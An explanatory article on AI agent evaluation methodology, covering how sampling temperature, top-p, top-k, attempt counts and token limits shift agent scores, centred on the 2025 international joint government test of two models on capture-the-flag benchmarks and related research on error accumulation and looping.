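# Temperature and number of attempts in AI agent evaluations, and why to tune them for each model before a full run

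## What an agent evaluation measures and which settings it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. An agent evaluation gives the agent a fixed set of tasks and counts how many it solves. Companies use the results to choose between models, and governments use them to judge whether a model could, for instance, help someone break into computer systems.

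The result of an agent evaluation depends on the model and on settings the evaluator chooses before the run. These include the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is, and the number of attempts at each task. Adjusting either setting can change one model's score a lot and another's very little.

### One attempt at a coding task

*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) includes the complete record of an agent working on a small problem. The program around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the prompt, the tools and the loop. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead, and their loose use of the term prompted Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The scaffold here was mini-swe-agent, which has a core loop of about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, the command line.

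The problem was about Collatz sequences, which can start with any positive whole number. If a number in the sequence is even, the next number is half of it, and if it is odd, the next is three times it plus one. Mathematicians conjecture that every such sequence reaches 1. The agent had to test the conjecture and find which starting number up to one million gives the longest sequence.

The scaffold first sent the model a prompt with the problem, a suggested way of working and some rules, including that each reply must contain exactly one command. The model replied with a command to list the files in the folder. The scaffold ran it and added the output to the conversation. Next the model searched the folder for existing Collatz code and found none. Its third reply was a short Python script with the command to run it. The output came back in about a second and showed that every starting number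 had reached 1 and that the longest sequence, with 525 numbers, began at 837,799. The model's fourth reply gave the fixed command that submits the work and ends the run.

Larger agents follow the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent adds each tool result to the prompt and queries the model again, so the prompt grows with every step. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and a long run can use a great many. Evaluators therefore limit a run's tokens, steps, running time or cost. These limits affect the score. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stops an agent that reaches its message limit and grades whatever output exists. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, that output will presumably fail.

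An attempt is one complete run from a fresh start, a trajectory is the full record of that run, and a submission is the answer the agent hands in. A program then grades the submission. For the Collatz problem, it could compare the answer with 837,799. Real coding tests need more elaborate grading. The grader for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug reports from Python projects, runs the project's own tests and passes a solution only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

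People use "attempt" to mean either a submission within a run or a separate run. In Inspect's standard agent, documented in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the "attempts" option sets how many submissions the agent may make within one run. After a wrong answer, the agent can continue with all its earlier work, and the fact that the answer was wrong, in its context. A fresh run starts without this information. Inspect calls fresh runs "epochs", and Anthropic calls them "trials". Some studies use both kinds of repetition. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, allowed up to three submissions per run, and averaged three independent runs. An agent could therefore submit up to nine answers to one exercise, and a reader told only that it had "three attempts" could not tell whether that meant submissions or runs.

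### The settings

UK AISI's *Options*, the reference page for Inspect, lists dozens of settings. The following settings most directly affect an agent's score.

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities for the next token before the software draws one; higher values give more varied text |
| Top-p | Keeps only the likeliest tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and discards the rest before the draw |
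| Top-k | Keeps only the k likeliest tokens before the draw |
| Attempts | Sets how many independent runs the agent makes at each task |
| Submissions | Sets how many answers the agent may hand in during one attempt |
| Token, step or time limit | Ends an attempt after a fixed amount of text, actions or time |
| Reasoning effort | Controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts |
| Prompt | Tells the model what the task is and how to go about it |
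| Tools | Determine which actions the model can take, such as running commands or opening web pages |

Models do not all accept the same settings, so it is sometimes impossible to give every model an identical scaffold, prompt, tools, sampling settings and limits. According to UK AISI's list, top-k works with models from Anthropic and Google and with two common ways of running open models, but not with OpenAI's models. The available levels of reasoning effort also differ between models, as do the defaults, so an evaluator who doesn't set reasoning effort may test two models at different levels without meaning to.

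### Success rates and their margin of error

The usual score is the success rate, which is the share of attempts that solve their task, averaged over tasks. An agent that makes one attempt at each of 50 tasks and solves 25 has a success rate of 50%. Another 50 attempts at similar tasks would probably give a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. For a success rate p from n independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the measured rate, here from 36% to 64%. Over many repetitions of the evaluation, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

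If a second model solves 30 of the 50 tasks, it leads by 10 points, but the standard error of the gap is also about 10 points, so the result is weak evidence about which model is better. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks five times each, always solving five of the tasks and never solving the other five. The score is again 25 out of 50, but the 40 repeat attempts add no information about how the agent would do on other tasks of the kind. As an estimate of that, the score has a standard error closer to 16 points than 7. Statisticians correct for this with "clustered" standard errors, which treat all attempts at one task as a group. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software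 library for comparing evaluation results, cites Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the figure that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as unclustered ones.

An agent's score can change by several points when the same evaluation is rerun with nothing changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. The success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Published improvements of two or three points fall within that range.

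### Why a score belongs to a configuration

More attempts can reduce the noise in a score, but the score still depends on more than the model. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how much the scaffold and the rest of the configuration matter.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks and success criteria of seven agent benchmarks but replaced their separate prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping with one shared scaffold. Every model ran at temperature 0 with at most 20 steps. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.3%, up from the 36.7% that the benchmark's creators had reported. This seems to be largely because the new tool format prevented many formatting errors. On simulated retail customer service, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6%.

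On the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, the ranking of two models reversed in the shared scaffold. GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original results, but GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7% in the shared scaffold. After reading trajectories, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. GPT-4o is the newer and generally stronger model, so the shared scaffold probably suited it badly. The older scores came from other people's runs, and prompts, tool formats and control logic all changed together, so it is unclear which change lowered GPT-4o's score. Still, the same conditions did not suit every model equally well. The shared limits may also have affected models unequally, since Zhu and colleagues attributed 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 24.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's to running out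 of steps.

To learn what each part of a configuration contributes, one has to vary the parts separately and in combination. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, did this with four scientific tasks: estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognising stretches of human DNA that switch genes on, and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task the agent had access to a published specialist model and had to work out whether and how to use it. The experiment varied five things:

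- how much the agent was told, from nothing beyond the task to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether the model wrote out its reasoning and kept it in view (three levels)
- how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer (four levels)
- the time allowed: 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the size of the underlying model, from three versions of Qwen3.5

The full factorial design included every combination, which gave 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations per task. Each configuration ran five times on each of the four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. Varying one factor at a time would have required far fewer runs, but it cannot show whether the effect of extra time, for example, depends on the model.

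In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some of its five runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on the astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. For the three tasks on which the specialist beats the general model, Wiedmann and colleagues scored the agent by how much of the gap between the two it closed. A score of 0 meant it did no better than the general model alone, and 1 meant it matched the specialist. Even after they excluded runs that did not clear a minimal score, only 46% of the variation in scores came from differences between configurations, and the other 54% came from rerunning the same configuration.

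They conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. If a share r of the variation in single runs reflects real differences between configurations, the share for averages of n runs is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.46, five runs raise it to about 0.81. That is enough to tell configurations apart on average, but not to measure any one of them precisely. On the galaxy task, the confidence interval for a single configuration's mean remained very wide.

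The information given to the agent mattered most on all three tasks, more than the size of the model. Extra time had a small effect on average, but the effect varied with model size. Models of every size finished more often with more time. The largest model also scored higher, but the mean score of finished runs fell for the small and medium models. Some of that fall could be an artefact, since extra time lets weak runs reach a submission and so enter the average, but the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under all three time limits. The effect of extra time also depended on information. Agents with little information finished more often without scoring better, while agents that knew how to load and call the specialist model improved on both counts. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps only agents that know what to do or are capable enough to find out,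 and that others may just persist with a bad approach until they submit.

The order of importance of the settings also changed with the model. When the experiment was repeated with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect, ahead of information. An evaluator who prioritized settings based on the Qwen results would have had the wrong priorities for Claude.

An agent's score depends on its setup as well as on the model, and the astronomy questions show this perhaps most clearly. The general model got 97% right when it answered directly, but averaged 69% as an agent with a weaker specialist available, because it used the specialist in nearly every run.

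Four tasks are a small sample, though two further tasks from medicine gave similar results. Temperature was not one of the five things the study varied, so the results apply to it only by analogy. If more time helps one model and hurts another, there is no reason to assume that all models respond alike to a change in sampling.

Ghaderi (2026) audited well-known agent benchmark papers and describes results that disagree for the same benchmark and model name. Readers often cannot tell whether the scaffold, the sampling settings or something else caused the difference. Better reporting would solve that problem, but it would not tell an evaluator which settings to choose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses that choice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by public bodies from nine countries and the European Union.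 The guide advises always grading every model the same way, but says that whether to use identical prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. It mostly leaves agents to other documents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint government test of agents, tried several temperatures on two models. If models respond differently to these settings, an evaluator must still decide which values to use in a comparison.

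## The joint government test that advised tuning each model first

In July 2025, public AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission published the first results of a joint test of AI agents and advised tuning settings for each model before a full evaluation. The institutes belong to the network that wrote the 2026 guide. In 2025, the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It released the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

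According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two earlier joint tests had shown that small changes of method can have a large effect on results, so the third exercise varied the method on purpose. Its main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain led the cybersecurity half, which produced the advice about tuning.

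### Two models and 119 hacking exercises

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The tests covered two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F. Each task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent gets some files or a running program, looks for a weakness and submits a hidden piece of text called the flag.

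The tasks came from two benchmarks. *Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024) has 40 professional-level exercises from four hacking competitions. Without hints, the best agents at the time solved only exercises that human teams had finished in 11 minutes or less. Intercode has 79 exercises, which were much easier for both models.

In the baseline configuration, each model attempted each of the 119 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,190 attempts per model. The evaluators then changed one setting at a time.

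| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | None; the evaluators worked out results for smaller numbers from the ten |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Prompt | Standard instructions | Extra instructions to reason; step-by-step reasoning with one worked example |
| Tools | Command line and Python, among others | No command-line tool; no Python tool |

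The prompt variations were an exception. They ran at a temperature of 1.0, and the evaluators compared them with a separate baseline at 1.0.

Wiedmann and colleagues used a full factorial design, but the joint test changed one setting at a time, so it could not show whether, for instance, a larger token limit helps more at a high temperature. Both models ran at every temperature, however, so the analysts could check whether the effect of temperature depended on the model.

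### How the analysts separated the effects

The analysts estimated the effect of each setting using HiBayES (short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling), a statistical framework from UK AISI. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues designed it for evaluations that produce little data, often because each run is expensive (*HiBayES*, 2025). Solving a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, according to UK AISI's shorter account of the method, also titled *HiBayES*.

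"Hierarchical" refers to the structure of the data, in which attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to benchmarks. HiBayES uses partial pooling, a compromise between averaging all the attempts together, which ignores this structure, and estimating each task only from its own ten attempts, which gives noisy figures. Each task gets its own estimate, but the method pulls it towards the average of related tasks, more strongly where there are fewer data. If an agent solves a task in its only attempt, on a benchmark where it usually fails, the estimate for that task will be well below 100%.

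A Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about how large each effect is likely to be, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The result is a range of plausible values for each effect, often given as a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior and the rest of the statistical model are right.

The statistical model that fitted the joint test best works in three steps. At the top is an expected success rate p, which depends on a sum of effects:

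ln(p/(1 − p)) = benchmark and task + AI model + temperature + (AI model × temperature) + token limit + prompt + tools

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the effects can add up without pushing a success rate below 0% or above 100%. An effect of +1 raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%.

Next, each task gets its own success rate θ, drawn from a Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ) distribution with mean p. φ controls how widely the tasks differ. When φ is large, all the success rates are close to p, and when it is small, many are near 0 or 1. The number of successes in n attempts is then distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ.

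Agent results often need the middle step. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, with ten repeats per task. The models solved most tasks either every time or never. A simpler statistical model, which assumes that success rates cluster around a single value, fits such data badly, and the version with the Beta distribution fitted better.

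The analysts fitted several candidate statistical models and kept the best. HiBayES usually compares candidates by how well they should predict new data, with a penalty for complexity. The best candidate included an interaction term, "AI model × temperature", which lets a change in temperature shift the log-odds of E and F by different amounts. The analysts gave this term a narrower prior than the main effects to make the computation more stable. The narrower prior also pulled the estimate towards no difference in how the AI models respond to temperature, but a difference still appeared.

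E's success rate fell significantly as the temperature rose, but F's did not. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. E tended to do better than F overall, though their credible intervals overlapped slightly. Changing the prompts or removing single tools had no significant effect.

The lack of an effect from tools is less informative than it sounds. The evaluators removed the Python tool or the command-line tools from the scaffold, but left both programs installed on the machine, and the prompt still listed the missing tools as available. The agents soon found workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line or running system commands from inside a Python script. On Intercode, working around the missing Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for E and by 120 for F.

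The prompts may have had a modest effect that the test was too small to establish. E's average on Intercode fell from 67.5% with the standard prompt to about 62% with either alternative, and F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with the worked example. Similarly, the analysts found no significant change in F's performance with temperature, but this does not rule out a small one.

### Higher temperatures hurt one model

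By raw success rate, E did best at temperatures around 0.85 and 1.0, and F did best at 0.55, the lowest temperature tested. E's average score on Intercode was 39.1% lower at 1.15 than at 0.55. This appears to be a relative fall, so a score of 65%, for example, would drop to about 40%.

The evaluators judged that E started to decline at 0.85. But if E was still close to its best at 1.0, most of the loss must have come between 1.0 and 1.15. An evaluator who tested only temperatures up to 1.0 might have concluded that temperature hardly mattered for this model.

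In the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks, South Korea's institute tested another model at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with five runs at each, and found no significant change in how often the agent passed the safety tests. Two AI models graded the results. According to UK AISI, across the whole exercise one grader disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, so grading errors could have hidden a small effect.

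E's fall suggests that choosing a temperature of 1.15 instead of 1.0 could change whether E or F looks better at hacking. At 1.0 with the standard prompt, E led F on Intercode by 67.5% to 56.5%. If E scored about the same at 0.55 as at 1.0, it would have scored only about 41% at 1.15. By this rough estimate, F would have led by about 15 points at 1.15 if its own score held steady.

To find out why E did worse, the analysts counted its tool messages, the commands and scripts it sent to its tools. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct messages on Intercode rose by 141.7%, but E solved fewer tasks. The analysts took this as a sign that variety can lead an agent to new ideas but can also send it on unproductive searches. They also counted repeated messages and found that tasks with many of them had very low scores at both low and high temperatures.

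Some of the extra variety may result from failure rather than cause it, because an agent stops when it finds the flag and otherwise keeps trying. In the standard-prompt runs, failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. With those averages, a fall in the success rate from 67% to 41% would by itself raise the average number of messages by a little over 40%. This figure is approximate because the averages cover both models and both benchmarks. Still, it is well short of 141.7%, so E probably did search more widely at high temperatures.

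The evaluators attribute the difference between the models to two other sampling settings, top-p and top-k, which discard unlikely tokens before the draw. E ran with a top-p of 1 and no top-k, so it discarded nothing. F ran with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, which would have removed many of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature makes more likely.

This is plausible, but nobody tested it by running E with F's top-p and top-k, and F with E's. Without that experiment, we can't tell whether E is a more sensitive model or just had looser settings. Both models had a baseline temperature of 0.7 but different top-p and top-k settings, so the difference that the analysts attributed to the models may be partly or wholly due to those settings. If so, using the same top-p and top-k for both models might have removed it without a separate temperature for each.

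### Attempts and tokens

The evaluators also studied the number of attempts, meaning fresh, independent runs. They ran ten per task and used the results to calculate what the success rate and its uncertainty would have been with fewer. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the existing results and measures how much the estimate varies between them.

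The uncertainty fell over about the first five attempts and then levelled off, and the evaluators concluded that going from five to ten brought little benefit. Doubling the attempts would have cut the standard error by 29% if they had all been independent. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and F did so with 45. For about half the tasks, a single attempt could therefore have succeeded or failed. On GAIA, by contrast, tasks were mostly either solvable or not. The evaluators suggested that future exercises consider pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

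E reached the token limit in a larger share of its failed attempts than F did. On Cybench, where the limit was 2.5 million tokens, the shares were about 81% for E and 19% for F. On Intercode, they were about 22% and 4%. F often ended attempts early using a tool for that purpose, and did so in roughly 40% of its failed attempts, compared with fewer than 10% for E.

When the evaluators doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, E solved almost no additional tasks. They had no Cybench results for F at the higher limit. They also used the completed runs to estimate the effect of smaller limits, counting an attempt as a success only if it had solved the task within that limit. By this measure, both models' results had mostly levelled off before the limit reached 1 million tokens. F solved more than half of the Intercode tasks with a limit of 125,000.

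The transcripts show that E often repeated itself. In 28.9% of its runs it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, compared with 12.4% for F. In 55.3% of its runs it wrote nearly the same reasoning on consecutive turns, compared with 3.6% for F. In one run E wrote that it was giving up because the system was "unresponsive to tool calls", then wrote this again on the next turn. The token limit ended many of E's attempts, but they had usually stalled long before.

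### The advice and the swapped labels

The evaluators ended with three recommendations. One was to find in advance, using a comparable model, the point where extra tokens stop helping, and to set the token limit above it. Another was to make sure that agents have everything they need to complete the tasks. A keyword search had found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of F's. The instructions for one exercise were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

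The remaining recommendation was to run "quick sweeps on a handful of representative tasks" to find the best settings. The evaluators wrote that settings such as temperature should ideally be optimised for each model before the full evaluation.

The sentence that supports this advice swaps the two models: "Model F's accuracy declined as temperature rose, whereas Model E was largely unaffected". The report's statistical analysis found a significant decline for E and none for F. The evaluators also describe E's raw success rate as declining above 0.85 and F's as less sensitive. The 39.1% fall on Intercode was E's, and the evaluators mention top-p and top-k to try to explain why F was *less* affected.

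The detailed results therefore suggest that E declined. The confusion may have arisen because F scored highest at the lowest temperature and E at higher ones, so someone who looked only at each model's best temperature could think that higher temperatures had hurt F. The labels are correct in the rest of the recommendations, where F is the model that gave up quickly and E is the one that kept going and ran into the token limit.

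The same sentence appears on UK AISI's web page about the exercise. According to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*, the full report came out after a blog post about the exercise, so the mistake probably began in the blog post and was repeated in the report.

The advice still holds despite the mistake, because it requires only that models respond differently to temperature. But a reader who used the swapped sentence and the sampling settings to explain that difference would conclude that tighter limits on top-p and top-k make a model more sensitive to temperature, which is the opposite of what the evaluators proposed.

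The recommendation also includes the claim that the two models responded differently to the "maximum number of attempts". The evidence for this is weak, because the evaluators never tested different maximums. They measured how much the success rate varied over ten runs, which differed somewhat by model and benchmark. Those differences show how noisy the scores are, and they give no reason to allow one model more attempts than another.

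The exercise also did not test a quick sweep. The temperature results came from 119 tasks with ten attempts each at five temperatures, or 5,950 attempts per model. The evaluators did not report using these data to check whether a handful of tasks would have given the same best temperature as the full set, so it remained unclear whether a handful is enough. There is some reason to doubt that it is. They wrote that even with ten attempts per task, the confidence intervals remained wide, especially after they split the results by temperature, tools or prompt.

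They also noted that they had tested only two models, both openly released, and had time for only two variations of the prompt and two of the tools. They said the AI models that scanned the transcripts for patterns of behaviour would have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

The agents were also weak by current standards. With the standard prompt, E solved about 10% of its Cybench attempts and F about 8%, which left little room for any setting to lower the score. Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete every Cybench task, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The evaluators warned that more capable models might make better use of a larger token limit. The size of the temperature effect could also differ for such models, so the 39.1% is best taken as an example rather than a forecast.

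The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since put its advice more cautiously. In early 2026 its members agreed that evaluators should choose settings to suit the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The guide that followed in July adds two points to the 2025 recommendation. Evaluators should tune settings on different data from the data behind the reported result, and the network counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They should also document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k. If the evaluators in the joint test had followed that last rule, they might have noticed the difference between E's and F's sampling settings before the runs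 instead of afterwards.

The guide's practices also apply to many agent evaluations. The network plans to agree on further practices with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

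## How temperature changes an agent's choices

The evaluators in the joint test suspected that top-p and top-k had protected Model F from high temperatures, while Model E had no such protection. This is plausible because of how software picks each token from a model's scores.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model gives a score, or logit, to every token that could come next. The software divides each score by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

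pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose an agent is about to write a command and has only three options: "grep" with a score of 3, "find" with 1 and "cat" with 0. Dividing these scores by a temperature of 1.5 gives 2, 0.67 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1.95 and 1. These add up to 10.34, so the probability of "grep" is 7.39/10.34, or 0.71.

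| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| find | 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| cat | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Raising the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them. "Grep" is about 400 times as likely as "cat" at a temperature of 0.5, 20 times at 1 and 7 times at 1.5. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

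### How top-p and top-k cut the tail

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) describes top-p and top-k as steps that follow temperature scaling. A top-k of 2 would discard "cat" at every temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, the software would then rescale the other two probabilities to 0.79 and 0.21.

The temperature affects which tokens top-p keeps. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95. At temperature 0.5 that leaves only "grep", and at 1 it leaves "grep" and "find". At 1.5 those two add up to only 0.90, so top-p also keeps "cat". Top-p therefore discards fewer tokens as the temperature rises, even though the agent samples unlikely tokens more often at higher temperatures.

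Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and the small probabilities of unlikely ones can add up. One of Du and colleagues' simulations has 10 suitable tokens and 30,000 unsuitable ones that score about 10 lower. If we assume for simplicity that the suitable tokens all have the same score, the chance of drawing an unsuitable one is 0.2% at a temperature of 0.7, 12% at 1 and 33% at 1.15.

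With Model F's top-k of 64, at most 54 unsuitable tokens would remain, and the chance of picking one at a temperature of 1.15 would fall below 0.1%. F's top-p of 0.95 would have done much less by itself, because the ten suitable tokens would add up to only 67% of the probability, and top-p would keep thousands of unsuitable ones to reach 95%. Real scores don't divide so neatly into two groups, but the example shows how a model can look insensitive to temperature because another setting removes most of the tokens that a high temperature would make more likely.

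### How errors add up over an attempt

An unlikely token often changes only the wording of a sentence, but it can also lead to a wrong file name or a deleted line, and an agent makes many choices in one attempt. If an attempt has 100 steps, each with a 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the attempt, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If a higher temperature raises the risk to 1% per step, that chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10 steps, the same change would lower the chance of success only from about 95% to 90%, so a test with short tasks could easily miss the effect.

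*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives ln(s)/ln(p) as the number of steps at which the chance of completing a task falls to s, where p is the chance of getting one step right. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps when p is 99%, and at 139 steps when p is 99.5%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo, but real agents can sometimes undo them. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, a 1% error rate has the same effect as a 0.5% rate without repairs, and 61% of attempts survive. If it repairs nine out of ten, about 90% survive. In the more detailed model of failure and recovery in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), survival over a long run also depends mainly on the recovery rate. The paper also cites an analysis of 2,518 trajectories in which agents rarely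 caught their own errors. A model that is good at catching its errors should tolerate a higher temperature.

The chance of an error also changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, then receives one word per turn and has to add its number to a running total. All except the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

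To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. The task doesn't reward a model for correcting a mistake, so it probably exaggerates how much early errors affect agents that can check their work. The trends were the same at other temperatures, so the experiment shows how errors spread but not how temperature causes them.

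Du and colleagues measured how uncertain models are about each next token at different temperatures. The uncertainty rose slowly with temperature and then jumped. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, which by itself adds some uncertainty. To isolate this effect, they made the model follow the text it would have written under greedy decoding and measured its uncertainty at the same high temperatures. The uncertainty stayed low, so the jump came mostly from unlikely tokens the model had already written rather than from the flattening.

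Du and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which each bad token makes another more likely and each good one makes it less likely. If the risk of a bad token starts at 1%, it rises to about 2% after one bad token and 4% after two in a row. Above a certain temperature, bad tokens quickly come to dominate. This would fit a sudden decline like Model E's, though they studied single answers from small models, not agents.

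Other researchers have argued that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord has concluded that it probably does. He had earlier suggested, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that an agent's risk of failing is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. A constant risk would give each agent a half-life.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that results averaged over many tasks can't settle this. If some tasks are hard throughout and others are easy throughout, most of the early failures will be on the hard ones. The attempts still running later will mostly be on easy tasks, so the average risk of failure falls even if the risk is constant within every task. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the risk within individual tasks.

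### Getting stuck at low temperatures

If errors were the only problem, the lowest temperature would always be best. But at low temperatures, models tend to repeat themselves.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same long stretch of text at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and looped less as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

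They suggest two causes, and reproduced both by training small models to find paths through simple graphs. The first is that the right step may be harder to learn than going back. In one set-up, the training examples went forward along the correct path 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. At a junction with five paths, a model that can't tell which is correct would give each path a 14% probability and going back 30%. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, although going forward is more likely overall. With greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

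The second cause is that small errors persist. When the correct behaviour was to try the five paths at random, the model slightly preferred one or two of them and kept the same preferences on later visits. With greedy decoding, it kept taking the same wrong paths and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures tested.

After writing the same text several times, a model also assigns a higher probability to repeating it. A higher temperature helps the model break out of the loop, but Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap. In the version of the first set-up where the training examples also included attempts at wrong paths, the model at a temperature of 1 still took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner. For an agent with a token limit, these extra steps can do as much harm as errors.

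Agents also loop because a failed action often changes nothing, so the agent gets the same observation again and has little reason to choose differently. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes this in a puzzle where the agent has to move joints in the right order. It found that conditions with more loops had lower success rates (a correlation of -0.69). Harder conditions may cause both the loops and the failures, so the correlation doesn't show how much looping itself lowers the success rate.

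*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) tested temperature more directly, using agents built on diffusion language models, which refine text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the agents repeated actions more at the lower temperature. But in one case, a method that reduced repetition also led to fewer solved tasks, because the agent needed to find a correct action, not just a different one.

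The best temperature may well lie between the extremes, because an agent makes too many errors at high temperatures and repeats itself too much at low ones. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a simulated robot did best at 1.25, somewhat worse at 0 and much worse at 1.75 and above. The robot sampled several possible actions at each step and used a second model to compare them, so it probably benefited more from variety than an agent that takes the first action it samples.

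The most detailed measurements come from single questions. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four models on coding, mathematics and reasoning about what other people believe, typically with 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak as temperature varied. Models always solve some questions under greedy decoding, and a higher temperature only makes them less reliable on those questions. They always fail the others under greedy decoding and need some randomness to solve them, so the chance of success rises with temperature to a peak and then falls.

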